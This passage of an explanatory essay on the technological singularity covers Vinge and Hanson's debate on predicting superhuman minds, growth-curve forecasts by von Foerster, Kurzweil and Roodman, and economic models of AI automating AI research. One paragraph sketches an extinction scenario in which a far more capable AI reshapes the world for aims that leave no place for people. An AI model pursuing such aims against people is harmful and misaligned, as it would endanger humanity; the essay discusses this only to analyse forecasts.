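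Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson answered that goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and already have sciences of language, logic, computation and animal behaviour that apply to minds very different from their own. He added that a group of people can understand things that none of its members understands alone. Hanson expected the future to be gradually harder to predict the further ahead people look, as it always has been, with no point at which prediction suddenly becomes impossible.

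He argued that economics still applies too. Cleverer or faster minds make some kinds of production cheaper, which gives output a one-time jump, but it doesn't follow that the economy will keep growing faster. This is a useful objection to inferring runaway growth directly from clever machines, though it assumes that the gain in intelligence happens once. If each gain leads to another, as Good proposed, output could keep jumping.

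How much social science can tell us also depends on what the world looks like after the singularity. Nick Bostrom, another of the commentators, thought that economic reasoning would predict some of the behaviour of superhuman agents if several of them were competing. If a single system ran everything, theories of markets would be of little use. The physicist Michael Nielsen relied on limits that hold in either case. For example, even a very intelligent machine almost certainly can't send signals faster than light. Such limits rule out some futures, but a vast number remain possible.

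In his response, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He still had an intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but he defended only the milder claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. He had even begun to find it plausible that a superhuman mind would be rather like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Its conscious part might be no deeper than a human's, but it would draw on vast amounts of unconscious work.

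In a post to the mailing list, *Singularity* (Hanson, 1998), Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that Vinge didn't mean "unknowable" literally. Hanson still disputed the timing. Most thoughtful people would agree that their descendants' world in a billion years is very hard to imagine, but Vinge expected that much change within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Hanson objected that growth had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and that computers had become far faster over the past century without speeding up growth much. The second objection was weak even then, because computers in 1998 did calculations for researchers but almost none of the research, so their effect on growth was little evidence about the effect of machines that could do both.

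### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

Much of the disagreement comes from a single word that people use for different claims:

- Nobody can predict the details, such as what superhuman minds will invent and when.
- Nobody can predict anything at all.
- Nobody can predict anything useful enough to act on.

Vinge's argument supports the claim about details well. Anyone who could forecast an invention in enough detail to build it would already have invented it. The exceptions are problems simple enough for people to have solved completely, such as noughts and crosses, where nobody can do better than a person who already plays perfectly.

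Vinge reasons that superhuman minds will create still cleverer ones, in less and less time. His argument depends on this prediction about what such minds will do. It therefore doesn't show that people can predict nothing about them, and it would undermine itself if it did.

Vinge sometimes put his view in its extreme form. He told the writer Kevin Kelly, in an interview that Elon University quotes, that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". But elsewhere he wrote that extrapolation breaks down and "new models must be applied", which means that some models would still work. In 1998 he explained that he had borrowed the word "singularity" from general relativity, for a place where a simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed.

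Whether a prediction is useful depends on the decision. A student choosing a career for 2050 needs to know which skills employers will pay for, and Vinge gives good reason to doubt that anyone can predict this. An engineer deciding whether to switch on a new system needs to know much less, mainly what goals it will pursue and how capable it is. Similarly, a chess player facing a much stronger opponent knows not to bet on winning, even without being able to predict any of the opponent's moves.

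Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the mailing-list discussion, made a similar point about insects. A butterfly has no idea what a person is thinking, but it flies away from large animals, which helps it escape people who try to catch it. That crude model would be useless against an insecticide, though, and people who rely on crude predictions about superhuman AI could fail in the same way.

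Engineers can't avoid making such predictions. Deep Blue's programmers had to decide that their design was sound without knowing which moves it would play. Yudkowsky uses the name Vinge's Principle for the general rule that whoever approves the design of a more intelligent system must do so without knowing exactly what it will do. The rule also applies to an AI that designs its own successor. AI systems already compete with professional forecasters, so they may be able to help people make these predictions, but people would still have to judge whether to trust the answers.

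Vinge never concluded that people should give up. In 1993 he wrote that "we have the freedom to establish initial conditions", though he admitted that the right nudge might not be clear. Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that if people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they would have no reason to try to steer it. Vinge replied that if the transition were slow, speculating about superhuman minds would be "a matter of life and death".

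### Predicting extinction or abundance

Vinge's paper opens with the forecast that soon after superhuman intelligence arrives, "the human era will be ended". It then discusses both human extinction and a golden age with lives as long as the universe allows. Klainerman traces today's warnings of extinction to the 1983 essay, although in the lines he quotes, Vinge predicts only that the world will pass beyond human understanding. It is odd to say that extinction or abundance will follow the singularity if nobody can predict what comes after it.

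A closer reading removes part of the tension. Vinge forecast the end of the human era, but he called extinction only "one possibility".

*What is the Singularity?*, a chapter from the futurist publisher Transpolitica, uses the analogy of a nuclear bomb with a random trigger. Nobody can predict when it will go off, but everyone knows that the result will be devastating. The example proves that a person can be certain about one thing while ignorant about another, but not that AI is such a case. People know what nuclear bombs do because they have exploded them, whereas nobody has yet seen what a superintelligence does.

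A better reply, drawn from chess, is that an outcome can be predictable when many different routes lead to it. Someone who expects extinction can argue that a system far more capable than people will reshape the world to suit its aims, whatever steps it takes, and that most possible aims leave no particular place for people. Someone who expects abundance can argue that a system whose aims include human welfare will find ways to provide it. Neither has to predict any particular invention. The two forecasts differ because they assume different aims, and the gap in intelligence between the system and people doesn't determine which aims it will have.

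Vinge was pessimistic about the goals of superhuman machines because he thought that rules strict enough to make them safe would also make them less capable, so competition between people would favour the more dangerous designs. He reached this prediction about companies and governments with the kind of social science that Hanson said would still be useful.

A person who believed that nothing was predictable would have to give up both forecasts, as well as any assurance that life will carry on much as before, since that is also a prediction.

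## Predictions from growth curves: von Foerster's 13 November 2026 and Kurzweil's 2045

Vinge expected models of the future to fail at the singularity, but he dated it by extending a trend in computer hardware. Others have fitted curves to much longer records and looked for the year when the curve becomes infinite or passes some enormous value. The most famous of these dates, Friday 13 November 2026, has passed.

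### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, calculated that the human population would become infinite on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist who worked on cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. He and his colleagues started from what biologists knew about other species. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so growth slows and then stops as their numbers rise. But people can communicate, and von Foerster's group suggested that a larger population forms larger "coalitions" against nature, which make life safer and more comfortable. The growth rate would then rise with the number of people, N:

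dN/dt = a · N^(1 + 1/k)

Here a and k are constants. The group fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that k was about 0.99. That makes the power of N about 2, so growth is hyperbolic and each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. Solving the equation gives the population in any year t:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

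Because 0.99 is almost 1, the formula gives roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. It typically missed the population estimates by about 7%. The predicted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so the formula could not support an exact day. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says that von Foerster chose 13 November as a joke because it was his birthday.

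| Year | Population by the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Time to the next doubling, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 34 years |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 27 years |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 20 years |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 14 years |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 3.5 years |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 | none |

In Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern writes that the predictions looked remarkably accurate until about 1993. That is true of the population totals, but the growth rate had stopped following the formula much earlier. According to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), it peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, whereas the formula required it to keep rising. Between 1974 and 1987 the predicted population rose by 32% and the actual population by 25%. The actual population had been above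 the predicted level, so it didn't fall below it until the 1990s. Anyone who checked only the totals would have kept trusting the formula for about 25 years after its central assumption had failed.

The formula also fails for the distant past. It puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began, as von Foerster and his colleagues pointed out.

### What broke the feedback

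In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer modelled the feedback loop behind this kind of growth, in which more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* recounts his finding that population had grown at a rate roughly proportional to its size for about a million years.

For most of history, Roodman explains, a better way to grow wheat or raise sheep led to more people, who were hardly any richer. In the last century or so, people in most of the world have used the gains to live better and have had fewer children. This broke the loop, because new ideas kept coming but no longer produced a proportionate number of new people to think of more.

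Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children." That is true of the formula, but the 1960 paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would keep the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time. Von Foerster's group thought this would be extraordinarily difficult, and mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on families with more than two children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. China did use coercion, but in most countries families chose to have fewer children.

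In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who wanted people to act on population growth before the planet's limits forced them to. The infinite population was therefore a warning about what would happen if nobody acted. Billions of people were part of this runaway loop, and they slowed it, mostly without meaning to. An AI that improved AI might not need people to take part, so their private choices would be less likely to stop the loop.

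Later data also moved the date. Von Foerster's group had calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, which made the forecast appear to be converging on the true date. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted a similar curve to data up to 1998, adding forty years of data, and got 2078, about fifty years later than von Foerster's date. They preferred a more elaborate curve, with oscillations around the trend, which gave 2052 plus or minus ten years for both population and economic output. They interpreted the infinity as a sign that one kind of growth was about to give way to another, and thought the change might already have begun.

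### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolates technology instead of population. In a 2001 essay on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, he argues that technology improves exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next. He adds that success attracts more investment, which tends to raise the rate of improvement itself. His main example is computing, where the amount of calculation a dollar could buy kept rising during the twentieth century as engineers moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

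In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass for human in conversation by 2029, which he treats as the mark of human-level AI, and that the singularity would come in 2045. He reached the second date by multiplication:

1. A human brain does about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so ten billion brains do about 10²⁶.
2. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy a computer that does 10²⁶ calculations per second.
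3. The world will spend about $1 trillion a year on such computers, which is a billion times $1,000.
4. The machines built in a single year will therefore have a billion times the power of all human brains today.

The year 2045 is when an exponential curve passes a threshold that Kurzweil picked, and nothing in the calculation becomes infinite. He expected $1,000 to buy the power of one brain by around 2020, so he was assuming about 33 doublings in 25 years, or one every nine months. If he had set the threshold at a million times human brainpower, the same curve would have put the singularity in about 2037. The calculation counts only hardware, so Kurzweil had to argue separately that researchers would learn how to make intelligent software, largely by studying the brain.

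In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept both of his dates. He describes the singularity as people merging with AI by connecting their brains to computers, which would give them millions of times the computing power they were born with. On this account, people would not become irrelevant, because they would be part of the superintelligence.

Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI no longer looks especially early, although in 2010 Chalmers said that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him. This supports Kurzweil's judgement about AI, but it is weak evidence for 2045, which depends on a further sixteen years of exponential growth and on its effects.

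### Milestones, S-curves and the complexity brake

Kurzweil also plotted the great events of history, from the origin of life to the personal computer, and showed that the gaps between them shrink steadily towards the present. Critics replied that the pattern could come from the choice of milestones. Because people remember the recent past in more detail, a historian might list events from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago. Each gap is half as long as the one before, so the sequence converges on the historian's own time. A historian who did the same in 1500 would have found history converging on 1500. Kurzweil answered by combining fifteen lists, including one from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, but modern people compiled them all and could share the same bias.

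Another objection is that exponential growth often turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The simplest S-curve has the equation

dA/dt = k · A · (1 − A/K)

where K is the ceiling. When A has reached 1% of the ceiling, it grows only 1% more slowly than an exponential would, a difference too small to detect in historical data. A good fit to the early part of the curve therefore says almost nothing about where the ceiling is. Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that engineers switch to a new technology when the old one runs out. They have done so four times in computing, which is a good record but no guarantee of a fifth.

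Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves objected to the assumption about software. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), an article for *MIT Technology Review*, they argued that building superhuman AI would first require a detailed scientific understanding of the brain. They thought a "complexity brake" would slow progress towards that understanding, because the deeper scientists look into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

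Kurzweil replied that the human genome, when compressed, holds only about 50 million bytes of information, so the basic design of the brain can't be hopelessly complicated. He also pointed out that software can improve faster than hardware. Computers solved one standard planning problem 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

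AI companies trained large neural networks on huge amounts of text without first working out how the brain produces thought, so Allen and Greaves were wrong about the route AI would take. The complexity brake may still apply to AI research itself, since ideas in many fields have become harder to find, as Thorstad's figures for drugs and chips show. But it doesn't justify a confident forecast that human-level AI is a century away.

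### Growth modes and random histories

Robin Hanson doubted that history follows one smooth accelerating curve. His *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998, revised 2000) divides two million years of world output into hunting, farming and industrial periods, each with exponential growth. A faster mode of growth starts out too small to notice but eventually overtakes the old one because it doubles more often. Total output therefore seems to accelerate continuously, although neither mode's growth rate rises and output never becomes infinite.

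Each of Hanson's growth modes grew about a hundred times faster than the last, and each multiplied output by a few hundred before the next replaced it. If the pattern continues, a new mode in which the economy doubles in days could appear within a century. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, his June 1998 mailing-list announcement of the work, gave a doubling time of between one month and four years, starting within about fifty years. Both forecasts rest on only two past transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, so Hanson was right to say that the pattern only "weakly suggests" another.

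Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* notes that the much faster growth since the Industrial Revolution could reflect either continuous acceleration or a new mode of growth. The distinction matters for prediction because continuous acceleration should give some warning, while a new mode could take over suddenly.

David Roodman's model assumes continuous acceleration, with growth rising with output as it rose with population in von Foerster's model. It adds random shocks whose effects carry forward, as those of the Black Death did. His data start in 10,000 BCE, when about four million people each produced perhaps $400 worth of goods a year, and end in 2019, when the world produced $73.6 trillion. In half of 10,000 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE, output became infinite by 1527, which shows how much the timing of an economic takeoff could depend on luck. When he started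 the simulations in 2019 instead, the median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026), an updated version of the work, still gives 2047.

The 16-year margin assumes that the model has the right form and reflects only how precisely the data fix the median date. Roodman tested that assumption by fitting the model to the data up to each date and checking its forecast for the next one. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was near the top of the predicted range, so the Industrial Revolution was a bigger break than the model could easily explain. All four values since 1990 were low relative to the forecasts. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that the model gives a 50% chance of annual growth of 30% or more by 2043. World output doubled between 2000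 and 2019, growing by less than 4% a year.

### Acceleration without a cause

Roodman uses a small example to explain why growth speeds up. An economy starts with one unit each of workers, machines, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. It reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to reinvest, the economy then adds four units to each factor instead of one. Each factor triples, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36. If technology had stayed fixed, output would only have doubled each time, from 1 to 2 to 4.

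In this example, the number of workers grows with output, a link that broke in the twentieth century. A curve fitted to earlier history reflects that link but doesn't show that it might break. In an online discussion of *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a reader argued that Kremer's population model had already failed in this way, and that models of early growth usually do.

The long record shows that steady growth of a few percent a year is not the normal human condition. Growth has become dramatically faster before, so another acceleration would have a precedent. But the date of the next one can't be predicted from the record. Similar methods have given 2026, 2047, 2052 and 2078, and nearly all the data come from centuries when only people could do research. The 2047 estimate is close to Kurzweil's 2045, but this doesn't confirm either date, because 2047 comes from the history of economic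 output and 2045 from the price of computing.

Defenders of explosive growth reply that AI could restore the broken link. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, an essay on von Foerster's equation, argued that slower population growth had cancelled the singularity, but that AI might revive it by turning money into researchers. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* argues that if machines can do most of the work that people do, more output pays for more machines, which produce more output, and growth no longer depends on how many children people have. A company can also install computers in months, whereas raising and educating a researcher takes more than twenty years.

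This reply is plausible, and Roodman also considers AI the most likely cause of another economic explosion. But it relies on a claim about a mechanism instead of the growth curve. Whether growth would accelerate depends on how much useful research each extra machine does and how quickly the remaining problems get harder, and twelve thousand years of economic data contain almost no information about either. Investors, companies and governments would still have to decide to build the machines.

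## Economic models of AI that does AI research

To tell whether AI research would speed up by itself, economists need to know how much progress extra researchers bring and how quickly the remaining problems get harder. They can't get these quantities from the long record of population and output. Their framework comes from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, in which both quantities are exponents in one equation.

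### The basic condition

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, the same computers can do twice as much AI work. Let L be the amount of research labour. The growth rate of A is then

(dA/dt) / A = k · L^λ · A^(−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers bring twice the growth. If λ is 0.5, they bring only 1.4 times as much, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth that a given team can achieve.

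The condition for acceleration follows in four steps:

1. While people do the research, L rises only when companies hire. If L stays fixed, growth slows as A rises, for any β above 0.
2. Suppose AI can do all of the research. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on its computing power, C, and on how efficiently the software uses it, so L = C × A.
3. Putting this into the equation gives a growth rate of k · C^λ · A^(λ − β).
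4. If C stays fixed, the growth rate rises with A only when λ is larger than β. In other words, the returns to research, r = λ/β, must exceed 1.

In Thorstad's fishing pond, r measures how much the extra anglers catch relative to how quickly the fish become scarce. The general growth equation, dA/dt = k · A^p, also applies here, with p = 1 + λ − β. When r is above 1, so is p, and growth is hyperbolic.

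Suppose β = 1 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months. If r = 1.2, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. Infinitely many doublings would then take 12/(1 − 2^−0.2), or about 93 months. If r = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last, so the total time grows without limit.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
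| Length of the second doubling | 14.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 78 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |
| Time until A is about 1,000 times higher | 30 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |
| Time until A is about a million times higher | 273 years | 20 years | 7.2 years |
| Time until A is infinite | never | never | 7.7 years |

The second doubling takes about 10 months at r = 1.2 and 15 months at r = 0.7, a difference that would be hard to spot in noisy data. But the tenth doubling takes more than twenty times as long at r = 0.7 as at r = 1.2.

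The ratio of λ to β, r, determines whether growth accelerates, and the difference between them determines how sharply. If β is 1, an r of 1.2 requires a λ of 1.2, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. If λ is 1, an r of 1.2 requires a β of 0.83, and the doublings take a total of 110 months instead of 93.

The model describes efficiency, so the explosion is in the amount of AI labour. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, points out that this leaves out any rise in how intelligent each AI researcher is. Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI could also do research that makes its successors more intelligent.

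### Estimating r from history

If research labour (L) and software efficiency (A) both grow at steady rates, the rise in L^λ must offset the fall in A^(−β). This happens when A grows r times as fast as L, so economists can estimate r by dividing A's growth rate by L's.

Computer chips give a high value of r. Thorstad cited an eighteen-fold fall in the productivity of semiconductor research between 1971 and 2014 as evidence against an explosion. Because chips kept improving at a steady pace, research effort must have risen about eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same period. Ideas did get harder to find, but each doubling of effort still produced about five doublings in transistor count, so r is about 5, far above the threshold.

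For AI software, estimates of r are much closer to 1. Anson Ho and colleagues found that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard has fallen by about two-thirds a year, so efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Research effort at the leading companies has also grown about threefold a year, which puts r near 1.

Even an accurate estimate of r might not be enough to predict a singularity. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects that the standard models assume λ stays the same however many researchers there are. He gives the example of a robot factory that hires more and more engineers to improve its production line. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. AI experiments also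 contain steps that must wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers would need some way to avoid all trying the same idea.

Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research effort people or machines can use at once. Better tools raise that limit, and three outcomes are possible when r is above 1:

- The limit rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, and the explosion happens as the standard model predicts.
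- It rises more slowly than the supply of researchers but faster than the technology itself, and the explosion takes longer.
- It rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth. Automation may then make progress faster, but the acceleration doesn't continue.

Trammell's model still produces no explosion if r is below 1. AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy can start with all of another copy's knowledge, but Trammell expects this to bring one large jump rather than remove the limit. He suggests testing this by giving increasingly large teams of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping. Hardly anyone has studied the question, so nobody knows which of his three cases applies.

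### Adding chips and the wider economy

The basic model holds computing power fixed, but the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022 as companies have bought more chips. If r were 0.7, AI did all the research, and computing power kept growing at that rate, software efficiency would eventually double every three months. An r below 1 therefore rules out acceleration from software alone, but progress can continue while the supply of chips keeps growing.

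AI could also help design those chips. If better software and better chips both multiply the number of AI researchers, and those researchers do all the work in both fields, growth accelerates when the two values of r add up to more than 1. The value for chips alone is about 5, so the sum is well above 1.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to a whole economy. Its model includes technological feedback, in which research in one field raises productivity in others, as when better chips help software researchers. It also includes economic feedback, in which higher output pays for more computers and research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

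In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for economists, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain the model in plainer terms. They say an explosion requires that each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. To apply this test, they need to know what share of income goes to workers, how quickly returns diminish in fields such as software and chips, and what share of tasks AI does in each part of the economy. They take their estimates of returns from Ho's work on language models and from a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who measured research productivity in industries from farming to semiconductors.

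With those estimates, explosive growth requires AI to do only 13% of tasks, if the share is the same everywhere. At 8%, the long-run growth rate doubles. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because returns diminish much more slowly in chip research. In a simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the work everywhere else, output becomes infinite within six years.

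The 13% figure depends heavily on how the model combines tasks. A simple example is an economy that uses only labour, where AI does 13% of the tasks and all tasks matter equally. Under the paper's assumption, known as Cobb-Douglas, a millionfold increase in the AI's work multiplies output by 1,000,000^0.13, or about six, even if people do no more than before. If every product instead requires all the tasks in fixed proportions, the same increase adds nothing, because people still do the same amount of work on the other 87%.

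Real economies probably lie between these extremes. Davidson and colleagues believe that such bottlenecks are important and would make growth trail off if AI stayed confined to the same tasks. But they show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Their conclusion therefore depends more on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks than on whether it passes 13%.

An economy that only just passes the threshold for explosive growth can still take many decades to grow dramatically. If r is 1.01 in the earlier example, the doublings take about 145 years in total.

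Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough, subjective probabilities that each loop could sustain acceleration without the others: about 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The loops most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest, because companies can change software in days or weeks but need years to build a chip factory. A fast explosion therefore depends mostly on software, where the estimates of r are closest to the threshold.

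### Is the feedback strong enough today?

Nine economists have tried to put numbers on the feedback as it stands now. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, begin by separating ideas that people often run together:

- A feedback loop exists when what a system produces today becomes an input tomorrow. AI has had such loops for a long time, and so have most technologies.
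- AI research is automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. Companies might still employ people.
- Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or computing power.
- An intelligence explosion, in the paper's strict sense, happens when capabilities become infinite in finite time.

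Full automation doesn't guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because the problems may get harder faster than the AI researchers multiply.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the strength of each link in a loop with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. To find the strength of a whole loop, they multiply the elasticities of its links. Acceleration is self-sustaining when

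(direct effect of A on new improvements) + (effect of A on capabilities) × (effect of capabilities on new improvements) > 1

In Jones's model, the direct effect is 1 − β. If AI supplies all the labour, the loop through capabilities has strength λ, so the condition becomes 1 − β + λ > 1, or λ > β, as before. Unlike the earlier form, the new one also applies while people and AI still work together, and economists can use it to look for the weakest link.

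The paper measures capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On past trends, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If r is 1, acceleration can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points at least double effective research effort, which works out to about 15% more effort per point.

To estimate the actual figure, the economists compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025 that scored 16 points lower. Studies from early 2025 did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster, but in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so doubling software efficiency led to only about 1.5 times as much research effort. The economists concluded that acceleration was not yet self-sustaining, but noted that the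 feedback was getting stronger.

This conclusion is sensitive to how fast software efficiency has been growing, and published estimates range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. In the table, research effort triples every year, as the paper assumes, and only the growth rate of efficiency varies.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | r | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
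| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (the paper's choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

At tenfold growth, the 9% estimate would exceed the threshold, and acceleration would already be self-sustaining. However, the fourfold gain is based on staff's reports about their own work, and the economists think it is very likely too high. If the true gain was only twofold, each point was worth about 4%, which is below the threshold in every row. The 9% is also an average since early 2025, so if the effect is growing, the latest models may be worth more than that per point.

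Two of the economists work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, where they wrote a note about the paper. They call the calibration a "very loose" first draft and say the most uncertain link is how much faster software improves when models become more capable. They don't think the evidence for any particular bottleneck is overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

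An acceleration might also be temporary, because Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies to training too. If two steps each use half of the computing power and AI can improve only one of them, training can never become more than twice as efficient. After what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, progress slows again unless AI learns to improve the other step too. A shortage of computing power for experiments could have a similar effect, depending on how well extra AI researchers can make up for it.

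AI progress might also accelerate only on tasks that computers can easily check, such as mathematics, software and AI's own training methods. AI that is good at AI research could keep the loop going even if it were bad at running a hospital or negotiating a contract. The economists think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. If they are right, AI could solve famous open problems while most of the economy changes slowly.

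Their main model leaves out the economic loop because it works more slowly. AI companies already run a version of that loop by using the revenue from better models to buy more chips. People can weaken it, for example by refusing to host data centres. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

### Why a singularity needs ever-shorter rounds

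The equations so far assume that every improvement in AI immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, AI researchers have to find an improvement, test it and often train a new model before they benefit from it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

If every round takes at least six months, AI can complete at most twenty rounds in ten years. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite at the end. For example, if capability starts at 2 and each round squares it, it grows to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and after ten rounds it is a finite number with more than 300 digits. In the smooth equation, by contrast, growth proportional to the square of A would produce a singularity.

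*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that a singularity requires two things:

- The generation times must shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.
- The gains from all the rounds must add up to more than any finite amount.

The second condition is easy to meet, even if the gains shrink. Gains of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on still add up to infinity. The condition on generation times is harder to meet. If the rounds take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a month and so on, their total is also infinite, so there is never a singularity, however much each round achieves. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 months instead, infinitely many rounds fit into about 101 months. This mathematical boundary is sharp, but it would make no practical difference here, because the loop whose nth round takes 1/n months would have run more than 10^43 times by then.

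The boundary matters more when rounds can't get shorter than some fixed length. Solomonoff's chip model assumes that λ is 1 and β is 0, so each doubling takes the same amount of research as the last. The doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and the singularity arrives after four years. It arrives only slightly later if each doubling takes more research than the last. With β = 0.2, which gives the r of 5 estimated for chips, it arrives after 4.7 years.

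A minimum generation time changes the result much more. Suppose factories need at least six months to start making a new chip. The third doubling and every later one then take six months each. After four years, chips are 16 times as fast as at the start instead of infinitely fast, and growth is exponential again, with speed quadrupling every year.

The roboticist Hans Moravec showed that, without such a minimum, Solomonoff's result does not require chip speed to double with each generation. If the second generation of chips is 4 times as fast as the first, the third 9 times, the fourth 16 times, and so on, the generation times are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, and so on, which have a finite sum. If later generations are only 2, 3, 4, and so on times as fast as the first, the sum is infinite and there is no singularity.

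Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and improving the main training run of a model takes months. An AI can take just seconds to rewrite the software that connects it to its tools, but such changes will probably stop helping unless the model itself improves.

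He therefore considers a different sequence plausible. Progress begins at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI takes over the work, each round of improvement gets shorter and growth is faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off as AI approaches some limit. Growth in the third phase is exponential only if each round brings the same percentage gain. If each round added a fixed amount, it would be linear.

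Growth can also be faster than exponential for ever without becoming infinite, even in a smooth model. Suppose that

dA/dt = A · log(A)

This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity is proportional to log(A), because they learn from one another. The logarithm of A then grows exponentially, so the number of digits in A keeps doubling at regular intervals. A might go from 100 to 10,000, then 100 million, then 10 million billion. The percentage growth rate rises without limit, but A is finite on every date. Kurzweil preferred this equation to one with a singularity because he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

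AI capability could grow faster than exponentially without ever becoming infinite. If it grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, capability would still be finite at every date. In models where AI improves continuously, this kind of growth occurs only in a narrow range between exponential growth and a singularity. In models where each round of improvement takes some minimum time, it occurs whenever the percentage gain per round keeps rising without limit. Rising growth rates are therefore weak evidence that a singularity is coming.

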